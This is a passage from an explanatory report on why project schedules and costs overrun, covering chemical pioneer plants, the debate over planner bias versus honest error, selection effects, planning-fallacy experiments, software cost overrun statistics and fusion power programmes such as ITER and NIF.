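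New plants also worked badly once built. The researchers had production figures for 43 of them and looked at months seven to twelve after start-up, when early problems should be over. Average output was 72% of design capacity, and 22 plants fell short of the usual minimum target of 85%. The nine plants that used only commercially proven steps averaged 94%, compared with 66% for the others.

In the researchers' second equation, each new step lowers output by about 10 percentage points. Plants that mainly process solids lose another 18, and waste-handling difficulties reduce output further. Output is higher when engineers can take heat and material flows from earlier plants instead of calculating them from theory. A liquids plant with four new steps, a fifth of its flows taken from earlier plants and a waste-handling rating of 3 out of 5 would run at about 41% of capacity. The total number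 of steps made no difference once the researchers allowed for the new ones. They think this is because proven steps rarely fail, even though the failure of any one step can stop the whole plant.

The two equations predict cost and output, not duration, so the cost shortfalls don't translate directly into years of delay. The companies did report planned and actual times, and start-up took seven months on average instead of the planned three and a half, although the great majority of plants finished it within four. Problems at start-up show why a forecast should specify what counts as arrival. Merrow and colleagues point out that a plant that produces nothing in its first year has, in economic terms, taken another year to build. They also found that design errors rarely delayed construction and usually appeared only at start-up, so a new kind of plant can open on time and still supply its customers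 late.

Hurrying the early stages didn't help either, and several of the plants with the longest schedule overruns had owners who tried it. A later RAND study, *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Argüden, 1988), advised sponsors to question whether a project needed new technology at all.

### Optimism, lies or honest error

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to bias among planners, who are either sincerely optimistic or understate costs and durations to win approval. He and his colleagues accept that bad weather, difficult geology and changes in scope cause overruns, but argue that planners know about such problems and keep underestimating them, in project after project. They therefore call bias the root cause and the other problems intermediate steps.

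They offer two kinds of evidence. First, they argue that honest mistakes would lead planners to overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them. In the data, underestimates are far more common, and the probability that chance alone would produce such a pattern is less than one in a thousand. Second, they cite interviews by Martin Wachs, a transport researcher, in which forecasters said they had revised their figures repeatedly because their superiors were dissatisfied. One planner had raised the passenger forecast and cut the cost forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project later disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts.

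Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute both the explanation and the data. According to Cantarelli and colleagues' summary, Love and others have argued in several papers that megaprojects are complex and uncertain, that people have a limited ability to forecast them, and that ordinary error can explain many of the overruns. They add that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic and that a team may correct its members' optimism. They also think that researchers who start by assuming bias risk being biased themselves.

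Part of the disagreement is about what to call the cause of a delay. In the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg writes that plans often fail to account for complexity and unplanned events, which leaves too little spare time in the schedule. Love's side would agree, but the two sides differ over whether a planner who leaves out an unforeseen problem has made a reasonable mistake or ignored a long record of similar problems.

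The direction of the errors doesn't settle the question, because honest mistakes can also run mostly in one direction. According to Merrow and colleagues, when engineers discover a problem with a new process, the solution is nearly always an addition, such as a unit to remove impurities or a more expensive alloy. An estimator who honestly lists everything known at the time will therefore tend to estimate too low. Flyvbjerg could reply that an estimator who has seen this happen before should allow for it. Merrow and colleagues give some reasons why companies didn't. Most of their plants were conventional, and they estimated those fairly well. Many companies also kept poor records of old estimates, and managers treated each failure as a special case.

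The interviews are good evidence that some planners lie, but they don't show how often planners lie or how much of the average overrun is due to lying. The RAND data also include several cases in which managers rejected an estimate as too high, and the estimators then cut the contingency and made more favourable assumptions. The reduced estimates were even further below the final cost than the originals. Merrow and colleagues dropped those cases from their analysis, so this kind of pressure doesn't explain their main results.

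Cantarelli co-wrote the 2018 paper with Flyvbjerg, and Jeffrey Pinto, who worked with Cantarelli on the 2025 review, has written with Lavagnon Ika and Love. The review concludes that the science is "far from settled". It cites a 2022 paper in which Ika, Love and Pinto argue that bias and error together explain overruns better than either does alone.

### How choosing projects creates overruns

A third explanation is that sponsors are more likely to approve projects with low estimates, some of which are low by mistake. The estimates for approved projects are therefore too low on average, even if estimators are honest and their estimates for all proposed projects are right on average. Quirk and Terasawa made this argument about pioneer projects in 1986, and Eliasson and Fosgerau made it about transport projects in 2013.

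Suppose 300 towns each propose a tram line that would take ten years to build. The estimates are imprecise but correct on average, with 100 at eight years, 100 at ten and 100 at twelve. The government then approves every line with an estimate of ten years or less.

| Estimate | Proposals | Approved | Schedule overrun if built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 100 | 100 | 25% |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 0% |
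| 12 years | 100 | 0 | would have been −17% |

Half of the 200 completed lines were 25% late and none was early, so a researcher who studies them will find a mean overrun of 12.5%. The lines that would have finished early were never built. The errors are therefore all in the same direction, as in Flyvbjerg's data, even though every estimator was honest and the group as a whole had no bias.

Selection has a bigger effect when estimates are less precise. If the estimators had said five, ten or fifteen years, the government would have approved the first two groups, and the mean overrun would have been 50%. Estimates for new technology are especially imprecise, so selection alone would produce larger overruns for pioneer plants than for conventional ones, which is the pattern the RAND study found. In the companies it covered, a high early estimate could keep a project in the laboratory, and the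 data included only plants that were built. Selection may therefore account for some of the 49% figure.

The researchers warned that directly comparing cost estimates favours the projects that use the most new technology and are the least defined, because their estimates fall furthest below the final cost. Some chemical and oil companies tried to compensate by requiring expected after-tax returns of 25% to 40% from plants with unproven technology.

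Selection is unlikely to be the full explanation, because it doesn't account for what Wachs's forecasters told him. It is also hard to measure, because rejected projects have no final dates to compare with those of approved ones. Researchers could ask independent estimators to assess every proposal before the decision, then check whether the approved ones had unusually low estimates for their type.

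### Who made the estimate

For adjusting a sponsor's plan, the size of past overruns matters more than their causes. Overruns are measured against sponsors' own figures, so they already include any effects of optimism, lies, omissions and selection. If a sponsor wins approval for a reactor with a ten-year plan, and the plan resembles those behind the 40% median overrun, fourteen years is a reasonable P50 whichever side is right about the causes. The uplift would be wrong only if something had changed, for example if sponsors had started adding their own.

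The reason for past overruns becomes important when the forecaster has no stake in approval. If sponsors deliberately understated how long projects would take, the forecaster has reason to distrust a sponsor's figures, since copying stage durations from the sponsor's plan also copies any lies in them. But this is no reason for forecasters to lengthen their own estimates.

Sincere optimism carries over only partly to outsiders' forecasts. Outsiders can take the inside view too, but Buehler and colleagues found optimistic bias only in people's forecasts of their own tasks. Somebody forecasting another organisation's project may therefore need a smaller correction than the people running it.

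Of the causes of megaproject overruns, omitted work applies most fully to technology forecasts. Even an engineer with no stake in a project can't list a purification unit that nobody yet knows it will need. The RAND study suggests that the allowance for omitted work should vary with the share of unproven technology and how well the project is defined. A flat percentage would be too high for a well-defined conventional plant and far too low for a process still in the laboratory. The allowance doesn't apply to a forecast from a measured trend, which has no list of steps.

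An unbiased forecast needs no correction for selection if nobody chose it for being early. In the tram example, adding 12.5% to all 300 estimates would make them too long on average. But outsiders' forecasts can also be selected for being early. If ten people independently forecast the same technology and a newspaper reports only the earliest date, that forecast has gone through the same kind of selection as the estimate for an approved tram line. A reader who sees only one forecast should ask how it was selected.

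Suppose an outsider independently estimates that the reactor will take ten years. The median should stay at ten if past overruns came entirely from lies and selection, but rise to fourteen if they came entirely from work that the outsider would also miss. An even split would give twelve. The reactor data don't show what the split was, so an outsider can defend any median between ten and fourteen years, and should say what split the chosen figure assumes.

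Ika and others doubt that this kind of statistical correction suits the most unusual projects, because it leaves out unknown unknowns. Where nobody can put a probability on what might go wrong, they suggest simple rules of thumb, according to *The C-BA method* by Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues. The RAND results support a more moderate position. Nobody could have named each plant's problems in advance, but the researchers could largely explain the size of the resulting errors by how much of the plant was new and how much the planners had already worked out.

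## Software projects and everyday tasks: how far estimates fall short

People finish essays, tax returns and small programs within days or weeks, so researchers can run experiments on them, which they can't do with megaprojects. A researcher can ask each person for both a best guess and a finish date that assumes no surprises, then see which was closer to the actual date.

### Best guesses that resemble best cases

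Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked each for three dates. The table gives the average answers, in days from the call, for the 33 who handed in a thesis, except in the last column, which covers all 37.

| Estimate | Average | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 days | 11% |
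| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 days | 49% |
| Actual | 55.5 days | |

The students' best-case estimate is slightly more optimistic than a no-surprises forecast because it also assumes good luck. Even so, their best guess was only 6.5 days later than their best case, while the theses took 28 days longer than the best case. The students had allowed for less than a quarter of the delay, and their worst-case estimate was close to a P50. The averages understate the problem because they leave out the other four students, who had still not submitted two semesters after the call.

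In a second study, students each named a school assignment and a personal task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. The assignments took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the personal tasks took 9.2 days instead of 5.0, an overrun of 84% for both. On average, the students were 74% sure of their dates for the assignments but met only 37% of them, and were 70% sure for the personal tasks but met only 43%. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy made equally optimistic predictions.

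Much of this delay came from starting late, not from obstacles. In a later experiment, students given one week to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour finished after 4.3 days on average, and those given two weeks finished after 9.1 days. An 84% overrun on errands is therefore weak evidence about overruns on a program or a reactor, where the work itself fills most of the time.

The tutorial experiment also tested a correction, in which some students first worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits and described how that might happen. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, while students without this exercise predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. But the typical error was just under two days in both groups, because the first group's predictions were too long about as often as they were too short. The thesis students' worst-case dates were also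 less biased than their best guesses, but both missed by about 23 days on average. Adding time can make forecasts right on average without showing which projects will be late.

### Imagining the worst and imagining the ideal

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tried to reduce optimism by making people think about what could go wrong. In their first experiment, 81 students each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete an assignment. The realistic accounts contained an average of 0.5 problems, compared with 0.1 in the best cases and 5.9 in the worst. If the worst cases had come true, students would have finished 0.7 days after the deadline.

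Those students then predicted that they would actually finish 1.4 days before the deadline, not significantly different from the other groups' predictions. On average, students across all the groups finished right on the deadline. No student expected to miss it, but 20% did.

Asking for several scenarios didn't help either. When students wrote three different accounts, only the first was related to their final prediction. In another experiment, students wrote both a best and a worst case. On average, they predicted they would finish 1.8 days before the deadline but finished 0.7 days before it. Their worst-case dates averaged 0.4 days before the deadline, which was closer to the actual finish than their predictions were.

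The students generally found their worst cases implausible, but that only partly explains why they ignored them. In an experiment on tax returns, even plausible pessimistic scenarios had no effect. People did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long somebody else would take. Writing a worst case, like doing a premortem, makes people name obstacles, but these experiments suggest that it may not change the date they give for their own work.

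*Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions*, by the software researcher Magne Jørgensen, describes three studies in which one group directly estimated the most likely effort for a task, meaning hours of work rather than calendar time. Another group first estimated the effort under ideal conditions, with no disturbances and full productivity. After a reminder that such conditions are rare, this group estimated the most likely effort.

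| Task | Most likely effort, asked directly | Most likely effort, asked after ideal effort | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that recommends running shoes | 51 hours | 105 hours | 100 hours, estimated by an experienced company |
| Copying and binding 25 sets of book chapters | 75 minutes | 120 minutes | 140 minutes in the researchers' own trial |
| Application delivered in three releases | 403 hours | 520 hours | about 600 hours of actual work |

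The direct estimates contained almost no allowance for problems. In the copying task, developers who gave a most likely time straight away had a median of 75 minutes, while those asked to assume ideal conditions had a median of 83. In the running-shoe task, a quarter of the developers who had given a most likely time didn't lower it when they were then asked to assume ideal conditions.

The wording of the request mattered. Some developers in the copying task first estimated a minimum, which they understood as an effort they had only a 5% chance of beating. Their estimates of the most likely effort, at 63 minutes, were no higher than the direct estimates. Jørgensen suggests that people remember past work as events, not as a distribution, so asking about conditions helps them more than asking about probabilities.

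The evidence is promising but limited. The application study had seven developers for each method and release, and its differences were not statistically significant. The tasks were small, and the developers didn't carry them out. Jørgensen lists pessimistic scenarios among the methods that reduce underestimation and cites Newby-Clark and colleagues, but the students in their study didn't change their final predictions. The results probably differ because people can dismiss a worst case as far-fetched, but few will insist that their working conditions are ideal. A planner can therefore ask for the no-surprises estimate first, label it as such, and only then ask for a forecast.

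### The 189% overrun

For many years the best-known figure on software estimates came from a survey of executives by the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its *Chaos Report*, first published in 1994 and reissued in 2014, estimated that companies would cancel 31.1% of software projects and that another 52.7% would cost 189% of their original estimates. Taken literally, that is an overrun of 89%, but the firm has also described it as an overrun of 189%. For a project with a budget of $1 million, the final cost would be $1.89 million on the first reading and $2.89 million on the second.

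In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken checked 50 web pages that quoted the Standish Group's figure for the average software cost overrun. Half described it as a 189% overrun, and the other half used wording that implied 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown of overruns by size and got about 89%.

Jørgensen and Moløkken also doubted the sample. According to a later edition of the report, Standish had asked a random sample of executives to "share failure stories". The average overrun left out successful projects, about 16% of the total, and may have counted projects that came in under budget as having no overrun. Standish declined to explain how it had selected projects, saying this would be like giving its business away. Jørgensen and Moløkken therefore couldn't prove the figure wrong, but they thought researchers should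 stop relying on it, and admitted that they had used it uncritically themselves.

Three peer-reviewed surveys, from 1984, 1988 and 1992, had found average cost overruns of 33% or 34%, compared with Standish's 89%. Those surveys included successful projects and Standish's average did not, but that doesn't explain the gap. If the successful projects in Standish's sample were exactly on budget, including them would lower its average to about 68%, still twice as high. A broader review, Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60% to 80% of projects overran their effort or schedule, by an average of 30% to 40%.

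Standish's later averages fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998, 45% in 2000 and 43% in 2002. InfoQ reported that the first drop concerned the firm so much that it left the 1996 survey unpublished while it investigated. Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, attributed the drop to changes in the software business. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubted that results had improved so quickly and thought the later samples might have been more representative.

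The dispute affected how projects were judged. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that exceeded its cost estimate by 146%, and a report that excused this because the industry average was 189%. A manager using a 30% benchmark would have considered the project a serious failure.

### Half on budget, a few far over

An average overrun of 30% can mean that most projects are somewhat late, or that most are fine and a few are disasters. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) had enough data to distinguish these cases. It covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, roughly half from US government agencies and half from companies, with usable cost overruns for 4,677.

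The median project cost exactly what its final business case had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small customization job, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, or about 280 times as much. That job accounts for about six percentage points of the 80% average overrun.

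The large overruns follow a power law, a type of fat-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a value shrinks by the same factor every time the value doubles. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted chance that the ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds *x* is

(*x*/2)^−1.3.

Of the projects that double their budget, 41% exceed four times the estimate, 16% exceed eight times and 5% exceed twenty times. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted the overruns significantly better than the main alternative, a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster.

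A power law makes averages unreliable, because a larger sample is likely to contain a more extreme project. With this exponent, the largest overrun in a sample ten times as large would be about six times as big on average. The mean cost overrun was only 27% in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's earlier study of 1,471 IT projects, which SCL's *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* (2017) summarises. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but a fat tail would also tend to produce one. The tail is even fatter above about seven times the estimate, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average overrun can't meaningfully be calculated.

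They think the cause is that parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one forces changes in others. To test whether this could produce a power law, they simulated projects with 300 components. About half had no connections, most of the rest had a few, one had 75 and another had 25. In each run, one random component went over budget and passed the same overrun to every component linked to it, directly or through others. Across 5,000 runs, the projects' overruns were consistent with a power law. The mechanism could therefore work, but the simulation doesn't show that it explains the real overruns. The simulation also let a single component cost up to 280 times its estimate, so extreme results were partly built in.

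As with the transport data, the true overruns are probably larger. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to provide data, and cancelled projects are missing.

### How much longer a late project will take

A power law has an odd consequence for a project that is already late. Suppose that the chance of a project lasting longer than a given time falls as that time raised to the power −*a*. If the project is still unfinished after time *t*, the chance that it will also be unfinished at a later time *s* is (*t*/*s*)^*a*. Adding up that chance over all later times gives the average time still to go:

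expected remaining time = *t* / (*a* − 1).

The longer a project has already taken, the longer we should expect it to continue. Under an ordinary plan, we would expect the opposite, because each month of work leaves one month less to do.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues published an exponent of 3.3 from schedule data for 962 projects. It describes how fast the probability density (the relative likelihood of each exact duration) falls. The formula uses the exponent for the chance of exceeding a duration, which is one lower, so *a* is 2.3 and the expected remaining time is *t*/1.3. The fit applies to projects that have run at least 8% over schedule. The table uses it for a software project planned to take twelve months, and also gives the median remaining time, which is 0.35*t*.

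| Time elapsed, still unfinished | Median time still to go | Average time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 36 months | 13 months | 28 months |

The average is more than twice the median because a few projects drag on for years.

The formula also assumes that nothing else is known about the project, but a team with two tested modules left to install knows more than that. Neither the formula nor the uplifts account for the chance that the sponsor cancels the project.

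The evidence is stronger for cost than for time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had almost five times as many projects with cost data, and they ran far more tests on the cost figures. The tail for schedules is also thinner. Of the projects past the 8% threshold, about one in five that reach a given duration exceed twice that duration, compared with 41% for cost. In the 2011 study, the one in six projects with extreme overruns went 200% over budget but only 70% over schedule. A forecaster who used the cost exponent for time would expect a project unfinished after 15 months to need another 50 months.

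Even for cost, the formula gives only a rough estimate. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the published exponent averaged 2.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20. For a project that has already spent more than twice its budget, the expected further spending is 1.8 times the amount spent so far if the exponent is 2.55, and 6.7 times if it is 2.15.

### Winning bids

The selection effect described for tram lines is particularly strong in software, where customers often choose between competing suppliers. Suppose a system will take twelve months whoever builds it, and the suppliers' honest estimates follow a bell curve around twelve months with a standard deviation of three. If the customer always picks the shortest estimate, the winning estimate will average 10.3 months with two bidders, 8.5 with five and 7.4 with ten. The corresponding overruns are about 16%, 41% and 63%,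 although the suppliers are right on average. The customer can reduce the effect by comparing the winning estimate with the average of all the estimates.

Suppliers may also bid low on purpose. Michael Bywell, a lawyer writing for SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, describes suppliers who understate costs to win a contract and expect to recover the money as the work expands. When the project runs over, the supplier typically blames the customer for changing the requirements. Bywell adds that if customers make their own reference class forecast, a court might find that they relied on it and not on the supplier's misleading one. He gives no figures on how often suppliers deliberately underbid.

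Indirect evidence comes from public clients, which often have to choose suppliers through competitive tenders. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) concluded that software projects for public clients were likely to have larger effort overruns than comparable private ones. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, public projects cost an average of 2.1 times their estimates and private ones 1.4 times. The medians were 1.0 and 0.9, so the difference in averages comes mostly from the projects with the largest overruns. Tendering is only one possible explanation for these differences.

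### Choosing a multiplier

The right multiplier depends on the kind of estimate it corrects. The table shows actual results divided by estimates, using the comparison figures for the three software tasks.

| Kind of estimate | Actual result divided by estimate | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal conditions or best case | 1.7 to 2.0 | Theses, copying task, three-release application |
| Best guess for one's own assignment or errand | 1.2 to 1.8 | Buehler and colleagues' students |
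| Developer's most likely effort, asked directly | 1.5 to 2.0 | Jørgensen's three studies |
| Organisation's estimate of project cost | 1.3 to 1.4 on average | Older surveys of software projects |
| Organisation's estimate of project duration | about 1.2 on average | Three older studies listed by Flyvbjerg and colleagues |

Doubling an estimate that assumes no surprises is a reasonable rule for a small piece of work. Doubling a company's project schedule would usually add too much, because the company has probably allowed for some problems already. But a single company can do much worse than average. Todd Little found that 106 projects at one software company took, on average, twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by almost 700%. If a company has records of its own overruns, they are a better basis for adjusting its estimates than an industry average.

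The best available figure for the P80 of a typical project is still the 58% schedule uplift for IT projects in the UK government's 2020 transport update. Asking developers for a safe date is a poor substitute, because in a study that Jørgensen cites, they gave almost equally wide ranges whether they were told to be 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confident.

No multiplier covers the remaining projects. An allowance large enough for the worst of them would make ordinary schedules far too long, and a later project could still exceed it. A sponsor can instead decide in advance how late a project may run before someone reviews whether to continue it. The projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data finished by 2014 and the surveys are older, so all these figures predate AI coding tools. The multipliers for software written largely by AI may be higher or lower.

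## Fusion power: missed dates and unmet conditions

Fusion power is energy released when light atomic nuclei join, as they do in the Sun. No power plant runs on it yet, so researchers cannot calculate a final overrun for it as they do for tunnels and software. But scientists have forecast its arrival for more than half a century, and some stated what had to happen first. Their forecasts help separate three reasons for missing a date: the assumed money never came, the physics differed from what scientists expected, or the engineering went wrong.

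Most of the forecasts concern the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen.

### Five budgets, five dates

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is a rare long-range forecast that states its main condition, the level of funding. The agency could not decide how much money fusion would get, so its planners wrote five versions of the programme, which they called Logics.

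| Version | Assumed funding | Demonstration plant running | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary, steady research budget | Possibly never | none given |
| Logic II | Growing, but new projects wait for money | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Growing as the technical work requires | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Limits on money are a secondary factor | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
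| Logic V | All reasonable requests met at once | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly was not cheaper. Logic II cost more than Logics III and IV because the laboratories' running costs continued for more years.

The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) would start in mid-1981, a prototype reactor would follow in the mid-1980s, an experimental reactor would produce net electricity by the early 1990s, and the demonstration plant would open in 1998. They also allowed for disappointing results. In 1979 they would rate the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor. If they then put off choosing the next machine until 1983, the plant would open in 2004, a six-year delay in a 22-year plan.

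### The money that never came

*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists the funding the US government actually provided. The table below gives its figures for magnetic fusion, converted to 1978 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Logic III | Actual budget | Actual as a share of Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $332 million | 81% |
| 1982 | $755 million | $328 million | 43% |
| 1986 | $794 million | $229 million | 29% |
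| 1990 | $746 million | $173 million | 23% |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $166 million | 16% |
| 1978 to 1998 in total | $15.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 30% |

Actual funding exceeded the Logic II level only in 1978 and 1979. By 1998, cumulative funding was 42% of what Logic II called for by then. At the 1998 rate, the government would have needed about another 100 years to spend the rest of Logic III's budget. Logic I is closest to what happened, and the planners warned that under it a practical fusion system might never be built.

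*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes how the program lost its funding. In 1980 Congress overwhelmingly passed an act calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant. President Carter signed it in October, just as the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried it out. After TFTR, the United States built no major new machine on the path to a power plant. Stephen Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the plan, but the budget figures support him.

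The 1998 date was therefore conditional on funding that the programme never received, so missing it doesn't show whether the planners were right. Indirect evidence suggests that a fully funded programme would also have been late. TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982, about six and a half years after the plan instead of five, an overrun of nearly 30%. Underfunding may have caused some of that delay, however, since the whole programme received only about two thirds of its Logic III budget from 1978 to 1981.

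The planners also expected a power reactor to need a plasma current of about 10 million amperes. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is designed for 15 million and will not generate electricity. Research-stage estimates in the RAND study of pioneer plants averaged 49% of the final cost. If ERDA's estimate was low by the same proportion, Logic III would have cost about $32 billion.

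Disappointing results probably explain only part of why governments cut fusion funding. By the mid-1990s, according to Dean, TFTR and its European counterpart had each come close to producing as much fusion energy as the heating put in, but Congress still ordered TFTR to shut down in 1997.

Later fusion plans also depended on funding that did not arrive. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. Dean reports that it assumed the yearly budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. The actual 1996 budget was $239 million. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), another review panel in 1995 called the 2025 and 2040 goals reasonable if the funds were available, but saw a "strong probability" that they would not be. At the time, the government planned to spend $860 million a year by 2002,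 but it spent $248 million that year. The 1995 panel's forecast was much more useful than the dates alone because it also stated the funding condition and judged that it would probably not be met.

### Ignition ten years late

A lack of money doesn't explain the delay at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. NIF uses laser beams, without magnets, to make a tiny capsule of fuel implode. US weapons programmes paid for it, and their yearly budget for this kind of fusion rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999. When the laboratory announced ignition in 2022, it meant that fusion had released more energy than the laser delivered.

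Dean wrote in 2004 that NIF was aimed at ignition "some time around 2010". The laboratory finished the laser in 2009 and planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, but did not succeed until 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Ignition came 18 years after Dean's article instead of the forecast six, an overrun of 200%. The laboratory's plan allowed three and a half years from the completion of the laser, but ignition took almost fourteen, an overrun of about 290%.

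According to Dean, physicists had calculated that ignition would happen at a particular laser energy if the compression stayed spherically symmetric. In the experiments, however, the capsules imploded unevenly, and small flaws on their surfaces grew until capsule material mixed with the fuel and cooled it. The thin membrane that held each capsule in place also disturbed the implosion. Over the next decade, the researchers switched to diamond capsules, reshaped the laser pulse and raised its energy slightly.

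This forecast was wrong even though the laser worked and the money was there. The physicists knew that uneven compression could prevent ignition, so the obstacle was not an unknown unknown. But they relied on simulations of conditions that no laboratory had yet produced, and those simulations understated the problem. A premortem would probably have identified the problem but not shown that it would take ten years to solve.

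Physics surprises have both hindered and helped fusion. Dean recalls that plasma was much harder to contain in the 1950s than scientists had hoped, but that in the late 1960s Soviet researchers announced that their tokamak held it far better than other designs. Surprises like these can make an earlier forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### ITER's moving dates

ITER provides the best record of engineering delay in fusion. Seven members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) are building it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating. Its managers track the dates of two main milestones, the first plasma and the start of operation with deuterium and tritium.

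When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected first plasma in about 2016. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* gives the next two sets of dates, and ITER (2016) announced another. Under the current schedule, from ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), research starts in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. The table shows, in whole calendar years, how far each earlier schedule will have overrun if those dates hold.

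| Schedule | Counted from | First plasma: planned date and overrun | Deuterium-tritium: planned date and overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2006 agreement | 2006 | 2016, 180% | none given |
| At the start of construction | 2010 | 2018, 200% | 2026, 81% |
| Revised in July 2010 | 2010 | 2019, 167% | 2027, 71% |
| Revised in November 2016 | 2016 | 2025, 100% | 2035, 21% |

The first-plasma column overstates the delay because the milestone has changed. The plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test at 100,000 amperes in a machine that still lacked key parts, with four more stages of assembly and operation to follow. The managers dropped that test and now plan to start in 2034 with a more complete machine and do 27 months of research. First plasma has slipped by nine years, but the later milestones have slipped by only three or four. Full magnetic energy, a milestone in both schedules, has moved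 from 2033 to 2036. The deuterium-tritium dates give the fairer comparison.

In 2024, ITER's director general, Pietro Barabaschi, gave several causes for the project's delays. The Covid-19 pandemic had closed factories and held up shipping and inspections. Some components that nobody had made before were harder to produce than expected, and some key parts needed repairs because of design and manufacturing faults. Parts of the manufacturing and assembly plan had also been too optimistic. Slides by ITER's Alain Becoulet list late deliveries, problems with the regulator and "unrealistic plans" among the causes. Barabaschi told reporters that the project could have foreseen some of the difficulties a little better, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*.

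Only the pandemic was clearly outside the project's control, and neither Barabaschi nor Becoulet said how many years of delay each cause added. But the pandemic can explain only so much, because by October 2020, about seven months after the first European lockdowns, ITER had told its members that it could not achieve first plasma in 2025. The schedule was then only four years old, and many of the faults must already have been present.

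ITER has been ahead of its schedule since 2024. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine main modules almost six months early. The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November. Workers lowered the 1,400-tonne load between two installed modules with five centimetres to spare on each side, according to *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), by the Chinese news site 观察者网. ITER said that assembly was six months ahead of schedule and that the last two modules should be in place in the second quarter of 2027.

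The lead covers only one repeated task. Workers must still weld the chamber shut and then install, connect and test everything else. The lead barely grew between July and November, and ITER has not announced an earlier start. ITER's 2016 schedule also followed 18 months of what the organisation called "sustained strong performance", yet that schedule failed within four years.

### What private companies have promised

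Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set a much earlier date. In March 2018 its chief executive, Robert Mumgaard, told the *Guardian* that he thought it could put fusion power on the grid in 15 years, or by 2033. Fabius Maximus' blog post *The bright light of fusion might burn away climate doomsters’ fears* (2018) quotes him. By late 2025 the company was aiming to generate electricity at a plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Its rival Helion was aiming for about 2028, according to All-In Predictions (2025), a website that checks forecasts made on a business podcast.

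Commonwealth's date for its power plant had hardly moved in seven years, but its test machine had slipped. The company first expected its SPARC tokamak to produce net energy in 2025 and later said 2027. If the power plant is still due by 2033, the time between a successful experiment and a working plant has shrunk from eight years to six. Helion meant to demonstrate electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024, but the machine started operating only around the end of that year. When early steps slip and the final date does not move, a forecaster should suspect that the final date is a target rather than a prediction.

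The selection effect described for tram lines also applies to these dates, because a team that announces 2050 will find it harder to raise money than one that announces 2030.

### Is fusion always thirty years away?

The old joke is that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, using 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. They recorded each publication's estimate of the years until fusion power, separated demonstration plants from commercial ones, and fitted curves to the estimates. They concluded that the joke was wrong because the expected wait for a demonstration plant had risen, peaked in 2006 and then fallen.

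However, forecasts can fail even if the predicted wait changes over time. When a forecast stays on schedule, the wait falls by one year every year. Takeda and colleagues report the waits predicted in different years, and adding each wait to its year gives the date that scientists were in effect forecasting.

| Year | Expected wait for a demonstration plant | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
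| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
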